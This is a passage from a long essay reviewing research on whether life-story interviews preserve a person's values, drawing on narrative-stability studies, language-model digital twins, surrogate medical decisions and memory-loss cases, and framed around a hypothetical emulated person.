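| Interval | People | Agency | Communion | Unfulfilled agency | Unfulfilled communion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (2003) | 105 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 4 years (2003–2007) | 104 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
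| 4 years (2007–2011) | 145 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 4 years (2011–2015) | 129 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 8 years (2003–2011) | 99 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 8 years (2007–2015) | 131 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 12 years (2003–2015) | 87 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The amount of communion in people's stories was only moderately stable over the eight years, with a correlation of 0.41. At that level, a little under two thirds of the people in the upper half in 2007 would be there again in 2015, compared with half if the two sets of scores were unrelated.

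It is also possible to work out roughly how far one person's score moves, which is what Halina's family would need to know. Communion scores had a standard deviation of 13.1. If the spread is about the same each time, the standard deviation of the change between two tellings is:

13.1 × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

This gives about 11 points for two tellings two weeks apart, and 14 points for tellings eight years apart. In the earlier invented example, Halina's emulation left out the most important winter of her life and its communion score fell by 3.7 points, about a third as far as people's scores routinely move in two weeks.

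The correlations drop after the first two weeks but then don't fall steadily. Kemper and colleagues had expected them to shrink as the interval grew, and they checked whether the younger participants' growing stability was hiding a decline, but the two oldest groups showed no steady decline either. A score may have a lasting part and a part that depends on the day, and a few years may be enough to show how large the lasting part is. The 12-year figure for agency doesn't fit this explanation, but it comes from 87 people who were between 8 and 20 at the start. The youngest had talked about little besides school and playmates, so it is unsurprising that their early scores didn't predict how they would describe their twenties.

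Two earlier studies contradict each other. As Kemper and colleagues summarize them, the students who wrote about ten key scenes kept their rank order on agency over three years, but not on communion. Sengsavang, Pratt and colleagues (2018), in *The life story from age 26 to 32*, asked 72 people for three key scenes at each age and found the reverse. With so few scenes, one unusual choice can change a person's score considerably. Many people also start families between those ages, and the stories of new parents in the second study became more positive and showed more communion.

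People can retell the same events without repeating the same themes. MainLife coders marked a wedding as communion only if the narrator described it with some warmth, so someone could mention the same wedding in every interview, but the later interviews could lack the theme. Stable themes are therefore not just a by-product of stable events.

In 1999 and again in 2009, twenty middle-aged people told researchers about the same stretch of their working lives. The researchers read each pair of interviews closely rather than relying on scores, and concluded that the core of each person's story about work was still there ten years later. This is closer to what an assessor would want to know, and it concerns adults over a long interval. But there were only twenty people, and a reader who expects to find a core in two accounts of the same career is likely to find one.

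### Are questionnaires steadier?

People's rankings relative to one another usually stay more stable on questionnaires than on measures of their stories. Köber and Habermas describe personality traits as substantially stable, especially after early adulthood, and scores on value questionnaires such as Schwartz's generally correlate more strongly over several years than the story measures in the table above. This difference alone doesn't show that people's values last longer than their stories.

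Life stories can show lower correlations over time than questionnaires even if what they measure is equally lasting, because a questionnaire asks the same fixed questions each time and so has less noise. Suppose the true correlation over four years is 0.7 for both. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80 would show a correlation of 0.7 × 0.80, or 0.56. Agency in life stories, which has a two-week correlation of 0.46, would show only 0.32, and communion would show 0.46. The actual four-year correlations were between 0.27 and 0.41 for agency and between 0.35 and 0.47 for communion. These ranges include the expected values, so the results are consistent with a true correlation of 0.7.

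If adults tell their stories more consistently than the young people in the two-week studies, noise explains less of the change in adults' stories, and the true stability of the themes must be below 0.7. Interviewing people over 40 twice, two weeks apart, would settle this, but nobody has done it.

Averaging several tellings would also reduce the noise. For a pre-upload record, three life stories told in different months would be far more useful than one long one, because a reader could see which events and themes Halina includes every time and which she mentions only once.

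### The same interpretation

A person may also retell an event with the same feeling but explain it differently. In *Stability and change in autobiographical reasoning*, McLean, Dunlap and colleagues (2021) followed students for four years and collected 1,520 accounts of academic and romantic experiences. They coded self-event connections and exploratory processing, which is how far narrators examine what an experience meant. Differences between people were moderately stable on both measures, and more stable for exploratory processing. On average, students explored their romantic experiences more as the years passed, and they made fewer positive connections between events and themselves.

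*With a little help from my friends?*, a study of teenagers, found that self-event connections were hardly stable, with effects of 0.12 and 0.24 from one wave to the next. Redemption was somewhat more stable. To check whether the coders' standards had changed, the researchers recoded 30 accounts from the first wave after finishing the third, and the new codes matched the old at a kappa of 0.92. They suspect the stability was low because each wave included only one turning point per person. Whether someone draws a conclusion about themselves depends partly on which event they choose.

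The coherence of people's life stories is also partly stable and partly variable. *Consistency and stability of narrative coherence* (Waters, Köber and colleagues, 2019) analysed two life stories told four years apart by each of 98 adults, and accounts of very good and very bad events from 224 undergraduates. In both groups, the ratings best fitted a model in which coherence depends on both a person's lasting style of telling and the particular account. Köber, Schmiedek and Habermas (2015) found that coherence rises through adolescence into early adulthood, and that the theme connecting a story's events keeps getting clearer into middle age. If emulations resemble living people in this respect, someone who made a record at 19 and was uploaded at 45 would probably retell their story more coherently than they first told it.

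These studies all measured how people interpret their lives, but not whether they came to the same conclusions each time, which matters more for checking values. The answer is probably in the MainLife transcripts, since some participants told their life stories five times over twelve years. Researchers could list the commitments in each person's first telling, along with the reasons given for them, and count how many commitments and reasons remain in the last. Until someone does this, nobody will know how often living people keep a commitment but explain it differently, so an assessor could not say whether such a change in an emulation was normal.

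### Why the story changes

The simplest reason life stories change is that new things happen to people. After four more years they have more to tell, and in a fixed 15 minutes they have to leave something else out. This reason might hardly apply to an emulation interviewed in its first week. Its only new event since the scan would be waking up as software, though that would surely count as a turning point and could easily take up half the interview. For such an emulation, the two-week figures would be the better comparison, but they don't exist for anyone over 20.

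A second reason is that people choose memories to suit their present concerns. One married 28-year-old woman in the MainLife study said she had left out an old boyfriend because he was "kind of not that important to me anymore". She now told how she met her husband instead. In Deffler (2016), a doctoral dissertation that followed people through a change of identity, when an event became less central to someone's identity, they recalled it less and described it in fewer words, but what they did recall was as accurate as before.

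These concerns shift fairly predictably with age. In the MainLife stories, agency peaked in the middle of adult life and communion in early adulthood, and both then declined. Kemper and colleagues had expected communion to recover in old age, when people are supposed to care more about those close to them, but it didn't. They suggest that older people may have fewer, deeper relationships and sum them up in a sentence, as one woman did when she said how grateful she was that her husband had always stood behind the family. The coding would miss this. The study's only group of older people was born around the end of the war, so their generation may also explain part of the pattern. We don't know whether an emulation would show the same trends, since it might not retire, have grandchildren or expect to die.

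The listener and the narrator's mood probably also affect what people tell. Each MainLife wave had new interviewers, so the design can't separate a change in the story from the effect of a new listener.

Finally, people repeat more of their life story if it explains how they changed. Among the younger MainLife participants, those whose first story clearly explained how their personality had developed repeated more of its events later, even allowing for their age. Köber and Habermas give the example of an insecure student who becomes more confident during a semester abroad. If she says that the semester changed her, she can keep both the insecurity and the semester in her story. Otherwise, her earlier self seems to contradict her present one, and she may drop both. The same skill at explaining could make a change of values sound like continuity. A clear account of personality development did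 not predict how stable stories were between 2007 and 2011, when the researchers included the older groups, so the effect may be limited to people who are still working out who they are.

### Left out or forgotten?

When an event is missing from a later life story, the narrator may have forgotten it or just not mentioned it. In *Explaining change in content of life narratives over time*, Camia and Habermas (2020) compared life stories that 145 people aged 16 to 69 had told four years apart, then asked them about memories missing from the later story. People could remember these events when prompted. More recent events were more likely to be missing, but whether an event had been pleasant or painful made no difference. Both remembering an event and including it seemed to depend on how relevant it was to the person now.

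So if an emulation left an event out when retelling its life story, that would not show that the scan had missed it. An assessor would have to ask about the event, and the question should give away as little as possible. "What happened at work the year you were 23?" would be better than "Do you remember the man who drowned on your shift?", which already contains the story. The assessor could then compare the answer with details in the record that the question left out.

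A correct answer to the prompt would show that the emulation has the memory, but it could make the omission more worrying. If relevance decides what people include, an emulation that remembers the drowning perfectly but didn't think it worth mentioning may no longer care about it the way Halina did. Forgetting one call-out among hundreds would be less worrying. However, living people leave out a great deal for no deep reason, so a single omission is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the emulation left out the crew in every telling and, when asked, had little to say about why they mattered.

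People also truly forget things, but Köber and Habermas think the role of forgetting in these changes is unclear. They cite experiments in which talking about some memories made others harder to recall later. A long pre-upload interview might therefore strengthen the memories Halina talks about and weaken the ones she skips. If she recorded her life over several months, she would partly be retelling the earlier sessions in the later ones, and the overlap would make her story look more stable than it was before the interviews.

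### Misremembering one's own past

People also misremember their own past, and they recall what they felt and believed less accurately than what happened. Köber and Habermas note that people can't plausibly change the dates, places and people in a story, because others remember them too, but their evaluation of it can change freely. Habermas and Köber (2015) report that people tend to remember their earlier selves as more like their present selves than they really were.

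In 1962, Daniel Offer and his colleagues interviewed a group of 14-year-old boys about their families, their religion, girls and how their parents disciplined them. They interviewed 67 of them again at age 48 and asked what they had thought and felt at 14. In 2000 they reported that the men's recollections generally matched their original answers no better than chance.

The boys' original answers may have been wrong, rather than the men's memories. A boy of 14 may tell a researcher he likes being at home, because that seems the right thing to say, and as a man he may remember how he really felt. But this probably doesn't explain all the disagreement, and the men were mentally healthy and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

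Halina's record therefore contains what she believed about her life at 62, which may not be what she believed at the time. She says that she became someone who turns up in the same week that she joined the lifeboat, but a diary from that year might show that she joined because a friend did and nearly left by the spring. The record is still the right thing to compare an emulation with, because the scan would have copied the brain that held the later version, and a faithful emulation would repeat her mistakes. If she says in the record that she joined the lifeboat in the week she came back to work, but the date in the station log is five months later, an emulation that gave the log's date would give the family a reason for doubt. One that gave her own wrong date would be mildly reassuring, although anything that had read the transcript could do the same.

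## Does such a record predict what the person would choose?

Suppose a shipping company offers Halina's lifeboat station a new boat if the crew stop giving evidence to an inquiry into one of the company's ferries. Halina's emulation advises them to accept. Before the scan, Halina said she would never lie to an accident inquiry, even for the crew, but nobody asked her about keeping quiet. If a careful reader of her pre-upload record could work out what she would have advised, her family could hold the emulation to it. If readers can't do this even for living people, the family has no way to tell an out-of-character choice from one Halina would have made.

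Researchers have tested this kind of prediction on living people in two ways. Computer scientists have given language models a person's interview and asked them to predict the person's answers to new questions, and medical researchers have asked relatives to predict which treatments a patient would want.

### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest test that uses long interviews. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, following a script from the American Voices Project, an earlier interview study. This was only partly a life-story interview. The script allows about ten minutes for the person's life story, followed by a question about a crossroads in their life. It then covers family, work, the police, politics, health, religion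 and money in detail, and ends with 80 seconds for the person to say what they value most.

The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer the survey as that person would. They scored it on 150 survey questions, after excluding 27 because the interview had asked nearly the same thing.

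People don't fully agree with themselves. On average, participants gave the same answer to 79.5% of the questions the second time, and it seems unfair to expect a model to do better than that. The researchers therefore divide one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's own consistency

If Halina repeated 120 of her 150 answers two weeks later, her consistency would be 80%. If a model predicted 105 of her original answers, its accuracy would be 70%, and its normalised accuracy would be 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. A normalised accuracy of 1 would mean that the model matched her original answers as often as she did herself two weeks later.

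The Stanford team first published the study in 2024 and reported a normalised accuracy of 85% for the interviews. In November 2026 they released a revised version under its present title, with results from a newer model given the same transcripts. The table gives raw accuracy on the General Social Survey, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
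|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| A short self-description | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| The interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| The person's other survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

The original 85% is now 83% for the same model, probably because the researchers stopped counting the 27 duplicated questions. Other papers, including *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), still cite the older figures of 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews and surveys together. The transcripts are the same in both columns, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.88 must come from a better model. Such a test therefore shows how much one model extracted from a record that may contain more.

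A normalised accuracy of 0.88 sounds closer to perfect than it is. Someone who knew nothing about any participant, and simply gave the most common answer to every question, would be right 59.3% of the time. That is a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. A more informative figure is how far a model gets from this uninformed guess towards the person's own consistency:

(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

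By this calculation, the interviews take the model half of the way to predicting a person's choices, and interviews and surveys together take it two thirds of the way. Age, gender, race and politics alone take it about 5% of the way.

These are good results, but Park and colleagues disclose that three of them have founded a company that develops simulations of human behavior and that a fourth holds equity in it. They collected the data before the company existed.

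### What the interviews added

The interviews' predictions were ahead of the survey answers' by only 0.15 percentage points, too little to count as a difference in a study of this size. One might expect a larger lead if life stories contain values that questionnaires miss.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the interviews. The model was predicting survey answers, and in the survey condition it could see well over a hundred other answers that the same person had given to the same survey on the same day. A bad mood that day would affect both the answers the model saw and the ones it had to predict. When the researchers scored the predictions against answers given two weeks later, interviews led by 0.85 points. This advantage is small, but the later answers are the more relevant test for a pre-upload record, which has to stay accurate for much longer than a day.

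The model also did better with both sources than with either alone, so the interviews must have contained information that the survey answers didn't. What they added depends on the kind of question. This table shows agreement between the model and the person as Cohen's kappa.

| Kind of question | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behavior | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
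| Self-descriptions | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Political attitudes and voting | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The last row is disappointing for anyone hoping to preserve values. On social and moral attitudes, such as whether sex before marriage is wrong, the interview alone was a weaker source than the survey answers, and adding it to them raised kappa only from 0.37 to 0.40. The interviews were most useful for facts. A second reading by the model suggests this is because the transcripts stated or implied the answers to 70% of the factual questions but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes.

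The details of the stories also mattered little. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a point. Park and colleagues suggest that once a model has the relevant information, further detail barely changes its predictions. For questions like these, most of the relevant information may be as basic as the fact that someone is liberal, goes to church and owns a small business.

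I don't think this shows that long interviews are a waste of time. The General Social Survey covers general values, on which Halina and Owen, the harbour accountant, could agree, but not whom they would sell a house for. The argument for life stories was that they show particular commitments, and a survey of general attitudes can't test that claim. But anyone who wants to know Halina's views on abortion or public spending should give her a questionnaire as well as an interview.

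### Choices with money at stake

The games come closer to testing how people act. In one, participants decided how much of $5 to give to another participant. In others, they chose whether to trust a partner with money, how much to return when a partner had trusted them, whether to pay into a common fund, and whether to cooperate with someone who might cheat them.

The interviews did not help predict participants' choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the newer model's average error was 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with only a few demographic facts. Guessing the average choice for everyone also gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions, so there was room for better predictions. The normalised correlation between predicted and actual choices for interviews was 0.66 in the 2024 analysis and 0.48 with the newer model, although the newer model was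 better at predicting survey answers.

One reason is that the interviews contained almost nothing relevant. No transcript stated how the person would play, and the model found some basis for inferring this in only 5.5% of cases. Another is that the simulations chose the most profitable option too often, and giving them more information about the person did not correct this. Park and colleagues also suggest that interviews may show the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

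That last possibility is the worrying one for a pre-upload record. But choices involving a few dollars and an anonymous partner are a poor model of Halina's situation. She has turned down a better job for people she works with every week. A reader who knows that could probably predict her next choice about the crew better than her behavior towards a stranger on the internet.

### Other digital twins

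A digital twin is a simulation, like these, that researchers build from one person's answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. Other teams have had less success making twins that differ from one another as the real people do.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares digital twins that received rich personal data with twins that received only demographics. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the first group scored 0.748 and the second 0.746, a difference that chance could easily explain. Random answers scored 0.629. The paper concludes that twins may rely mostly on demographic stereotypes.

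Park and colleagues looked for the same problem and found it only when the model was given just a few demographic facts. Its answers then matched those of a simulation given no information about the person more often than they matched the person's own. When the model was given the person's interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed simulation 64% of the time.

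The two teams used different models and different questions, so several explanations are possible. The most important one here is that the Stanford twins mostly answered questions on topics close to their source data, while *Funhouse Mirrors* had its twins predict outcomes further from theirs. If accuracy falls as questions move away from the source data, a record will be least useful for the decisions where a family needs it most, such as whether to accept an offer that nobody imagined when Halina gave her interviews.

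*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports results for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. Digital twins built from it predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. The 88% is close to the Stanford figure, though these twins were built without interviews. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects found in experiments with the real participants.

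Having more material does not always help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the same dataset and a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. The model predicted 57.3% of new answers exactly when it received all of a person's earlier answers, and 62.3% when it received a representation that picked out the evidence relevant to each task. The gain was similar in a second wave of data. Likewise, someone consulting Halina's record about the shipping company's offer would do better to find the passages about loyalty, money and honesty than to rely on a general impression of the two-hour interview.

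Average accuracy can also hide failures with unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer personality scores from people's writing, and found that many models' estimates stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. GPT-4 did better than the others, but only for some traits. A model that guesses near the average for everyone will have a low average error, because most people are near the average, but it will be wrong about people whose values are far from it. Tests of whether a record preserves values should therefore report results separately for people with uncommon values.

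### When patients cannot speak

Doctors and families already have to decide what someone would have wanted. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and that only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. The usual rule is to follow the patient's advance directive, a set of written instructions. Without one, a relative acts as surrogate and tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgment. If the relative knows too little to do that, they choose what seems best for the patient.

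A directive can only cover treatments that somebody thought of in advance. The values history, which David Doukas and Laurence McCullough proposed in 1991, is meant to guide decisions about the others. Patients say whether length or quality of life matters more to them and what else they value most, such as thinking clearly, avoiding pain or not burdening their family. Then they state their wishes about particular treatments. This is medicine's nearest equivalent to a pre-upload record, although it is much shorter and includes little about how the person came to hold these values.

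In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined medical situations and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. They found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, mostly about treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

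Like the Stanford percentages, the 68% figure should be compared with both the patients' own consistency and an uninformed guess. If patients would have repeated only 80% of their choices two weeks later, 68% would be a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Uninformed guesses can sometimes be more accurate than surrogates. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered whether the patient should have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after an imagined stroke. The surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96%, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everybody would have been more accurate. Kappa was only 0.18. Across all four scenarios in the study, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, with kappas between −0.02 and 0.18.

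### Relatives as readers of a life

*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* (Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues, 2019) examined whether relatives might understand a person's outlook better than they predict the person's choices about single treatments. At a hospital in Riyadh, the researchers asked 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children to rank 47 statements about the end of life, first for themselves and then as they thought the other would. They call this ranking a life-story narrative, although participants did not tell stories.

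People's predictions correlated at 0.42 with their relative's ranking but at 0.68 with their own, so they mostly assumed that the other person felt as they did. After the researchers removed the part of the match that came from people's own views, the correlation with the relative's ranking fell to 0.26. Most participants nonetheless said that they knew the other's healthcare preferences well, and their average confidence in deciding for them was 3.35 out of 4. The participants were 35 years old on average and mostly healthy, so many had probably never discussed the subject, and older couples might do better.

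If Halina's husband heard the emulation's advice about the shipping company and said "She'd never have agreed to that", he might be describing his own values instead of hers. His opinion is still useful, but he should write down his prediction of what she would choose before he hears the advice, and say which events in her life he based it on.

In 2001, Peter Ditto and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether a written record corrects this tendency. They recruited 401 patients aged 65 or over, each with a chosen surrogate, who predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses. Surrogates in the control group did this without help. In the other four groups, the patient first completed a directive about either specific medical scenarios or the activities that made life worth living, and the surrogate saw it. In two of these groups, the patient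 and surrogate also discussed the directive.

None of the four versions made surrogates significantly more accurate, for any illness or treatment. Discussion did make some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. This discouraging result is the most direct evidence on whether reading about someone's values helps a person who already knows them predict their choices.

Smaller studies have mixed results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher were more accurate than those who had not, and a 1994 study in which surrogates who had previously discussed the patient's preferences did better. *I Wish I Knew* reviews later work and concludes that such conversations do not reliably improve accuracy, though they make surrogates less likely to say that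 they don't know. I give the trial with 401 patients more weight than the study of 60 pairs, but listening to someone explain their values at length resembles hearing a life-story interview more than reading a form does.

The trial doesn't show whether two hours of Halina's own explanations would succeed where a form failed. Researchers could test this by giving some relatives the full transcript, some a values form and some nothing, then asking all of them to predict the person's choices in new dilemmas. They should include strangers who have read the transcript, because a stranger has fewer assumptions to correct. They should also have the person answer the dilemmas again after two weeks, and report how often guessing the most common answer would have been right.

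Accurate knowledge of a person's wishes helps only if it reaches the people who decide. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multi-hospital study in which patients' stated wishes matched the care orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

### Predictors built from one person's words

Some ethicists would like software to help surrogates. The original idea, a patient preference predictor, would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar patients had wanted. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own writing and other records. They argued that it was technically feasible but did not build one or measure its accuracy. The results for digital twins give some reason to hope that such a model could predict answers to questions close to its training material, but much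 less reason to hope it could do so for unfamiliar ones.

A personalised predictor trained on Halina's record could give her family a prediction to compare with the emulation's advice about the shipping company's offer. If it predicted that she would refuse, they would have a reason to ask the emulation to explain its advice. They should not treat the prediction as conclusive, since the predictor may be the one that is wrong, and one that was always right about her would raise the separate problem of imitation.

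Families may not want to be bound by such a prediction. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Halina's family could take the same attitude and keep an emulation of her that was easier to live with than she was, even if her record showed that she would have chosen differently.

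## Can a person's story and values come apart?

Halina's emulation might keep or lose her life story, and it might keep or lose her values, which gives four combinations. Keeping the story here only requires being able to recount the main events of her life, since even living people leave out a lot each time they tell theirs.

| | Values kept | Values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Story kept | It describes the drowning and still can't ignore the lifeboat alarm | It describes the drowning equally well and lets the alarm ring |
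| Story lost | It can't say why the lifeboat matters, but still can't ignore the alarm | It remembers no crew and has no wish to help one |

An assessor who scored only how closely each retelling matched the pre-upload record would pass both emulations that kept the story and fail both that lost it, regardless of whether their values had changed. Brain injuries and dementia have produced roughly similar cases in living people.

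### Losing the story

In 1981 a man whom researchers call K.C. injured his head in a motorcycle accident and lost almost all of his hippocampus, a brain region people need to remember events. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he could no longer relive events from any period of his life or imagine personal events. He kept his intelligence and language, and most of the facts he had learned before the accident. In a life-story interview he could perhaps have listed the schools he went to, but he could hardly have described a key scene.

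More than ten years later, K.C. rated himself on a list of traits, and his ratings agreed with his mother's view of him since the accident rather than before it. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) review this case and several like it in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*. K.C. had been an extroverted thrill-seeker, and after the accident he was polite, friendly and reserved, so his case is not evidence that character survives the loss of a life story. The accident damaged much more than his hippocampus, so the memory loss need not have caused the change. The case shows that someone can know what he is like now without remembering anything he has done since he changed.

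The case of W.J., a student, is milder but easier to interpret. After a head injury, she could not recall events from the previous six months, including her first semester at university. Five days after the injury, she rated herself as she was at university and as she had been at high school. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related, so she wasn't simply describing her younger self. Her university ratings also agreed with those she gave about three weeks later, when her memories had returned.

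*Sameness and the self* (Klein, 2014) describes a 79-year-old man, D.B., whose brain had gone without oxygen after his heart stopped. D.B. could not recall anything he had ever done. He didn't know the year of his birth, and he said the British discovered America in 1812. Yet he rated his own traits consistently on two occasions, and his ratings were similar to his daughter's ratings of him. He could not describe his daughter's traits accurately, so he had kept more than a general knowledge of what people are like.

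Other patients are less sure of their own traits. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) reports on tests of a man who had lost memories of his past after his brain didn't get enough oxygen. He was less certain about his traits than the researchers would expect a healthy person to be.

None of these tests measured values. The patients rated adjectives, and a rating of how independent or unpunctual someone is doesn't show whom he would make sacrifices for. Agreement with a relative shows only that a patient knows what he is like, not that he still cares about the same things as before the injury. To test that, researchers would need a record of the patient's commitments from before the injury and would have to check whether he still acted on them when doing so required a sacrifice.

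Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that people without memories might judge themselves using only their present inclinations. To decide whether she is independent, for example, a patient could imagine facing a problem and notice whether she feels inclined to tackle it alone. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly, and Klein explains the same cases differently. He supposes that the brain stores knowledge of one's own traits separately from memories of events. If Juskenaite and colleagues are right, though, an assessor could still learn something from an emulation that had lost its life story. The assessor could describe a winter night, an alarm and a crew that is one person short, and ask what the emulation feels inclined to do.

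### Keeping the story

Frontotemporal dementia damages the front and sides of the brain and often changes people's conduct before it seriously affects their memory. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that about half of patients behave in sociopathic ways, breaking social rules they used to follow. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review, finds that moral judgment also changes in patients with the behavioral form of the disease. They are unusually willing to harm one person for a greater overall benefit, and they often treat accidental harm as deliberate and attempted harm as acceptable.

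Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked 248 people about a family member, usually a spouse, who had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The relatives rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and on 15 traits with little moral content, such as curiosity and humor. They also rated symptoms such as memory loss, and answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. The table shows two of those four questions and another about daily life.

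| Average rating by relatives | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Seems like a stranger (1–4) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Illness impairs daily functioning (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, but patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed as people.

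Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted this impression when the others stayed the same. A standardized coefficient of 1 would mean that a patient one standard deviation higher on one kind of change also seemed one standard deviation more like a different person. The coefficient was 0.73 for moral change, 0.15 for language problems, and close to zero for memory loss and for the traits with little moral content.

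The evidence about memory is weaker than this suggests. In a separate analysis of the 114 patients with Alzheimer's disease, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, about half that for moral change. It was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

The same relative also supplied both ratings, so a wife whose husband had treated her badly might have given him a lower rating for loyalty and called him a stranger because of that treatment. By calling him a stranger, she may have meant only that he was very unlike his former self. *The moral self and moral duties*, a later study of how people judge such changes, acknowledges that its design cannot fully separate similarity from identity.

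If the result applies to emulations, Halina's family would forgive gaps in her emulation's memory more easily than a loss of loyalty. The retelling would most directly test memory, which would matter less to them. Most of the relatives in the study saw the patient every day, so they had far more evidence than an interviewer can gather in two hours.

Juskenaite and colleagues report that people with frontotemporal dementia are usually unaware of how much their personality has changed, even early on, when their memory is still fairly good. People with early Alzheimer's disease have worse memories but describe their own traits far more accurately.

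K.R., a woman with more advanced Alzheimer's disease, described herself as she used to be. Her ratings of her own personality matched her daughter and son-in-law's descriptions of her earlier personality, but not how her daughter and a professional caregiver saw her at the time of the study. According to *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, this was because she couldn't learn new facts, including facts about herself. K.C. could update his self-description, according to the same model, because he could still learn such facts.

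Juskenaite and colleagues think it more likely that K.R. couldn't tell how other people would judge her behavior. They cite a study in which people with early Alzheimer's disease reported as much personality change over ten years as healthy people did, so the patients were still updating their self-image. But the patients' view of their present selves didn't match their relatives' view of them, past or present.

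Under either explanation, an emulation could describe itself as loyal because Halina was, and be sincere, while acting quite differently.

Less is known about how such patients tell their life stories. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, studied how patients explain their own moral reasoning. This is related, but explaining a moral judgment is different from telling a life story. Nobody seems to have compared life stories from before and after a patient's conduct changed. Some forms of the disease are inherited, so researchers could make this comparison by interviewing carriers of a responsible mutation while they are still well and again after symptoms appear.

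Even then, dementia would be an imperfect model, because it damages particular parts of the brain in a fairly regular order, while an emulation's faults might be spread evenly or follow a pattern no disease produces.

### How a story absorbs a change

Healthy people also change their values, and they usually have an explanation. One participant in the MainLife study said that burn-out had led them "to no longer attach so much importance to money". In this kind of explanation, called autobiographical reasoning, the speaker admits that a value has changed and presents the change as a sensible result of what happened.

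In *Autobiographical Reasoning in Life Narratives Buffers the Effect of Biographical Disruptions*, Habermas and Köber (2015) tested whether explaining how they have changed helps people feel continuous with their past. Using 150 life stories from the MainLife study, they calculated the share of each person's clauses that contained a lesson learned, a turning point or some other explanation of change. Participants reported how often they had moved, changed jobs, lost someone or had similar upheavals in the past four years. They also rated how strange their earlier selves felt to them, for instance when they looked at old photographs.

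Among the quarter of participants with the most upheaval, those who explained more felt less estranged from their earlier selves, with a correlation of −0.43. In the other three quarters the correlation was close to zero, presumably because people whose lives had hardly changed had little to explain.

This fits the idea that explaining change helps people feel continuous through it, but the quarter of participants with the most upheaval included only 37 people, nearly all under 30. With a group that small, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.7. The effect could also run the other way, if people who already feel continuous find their lives easier to explain.

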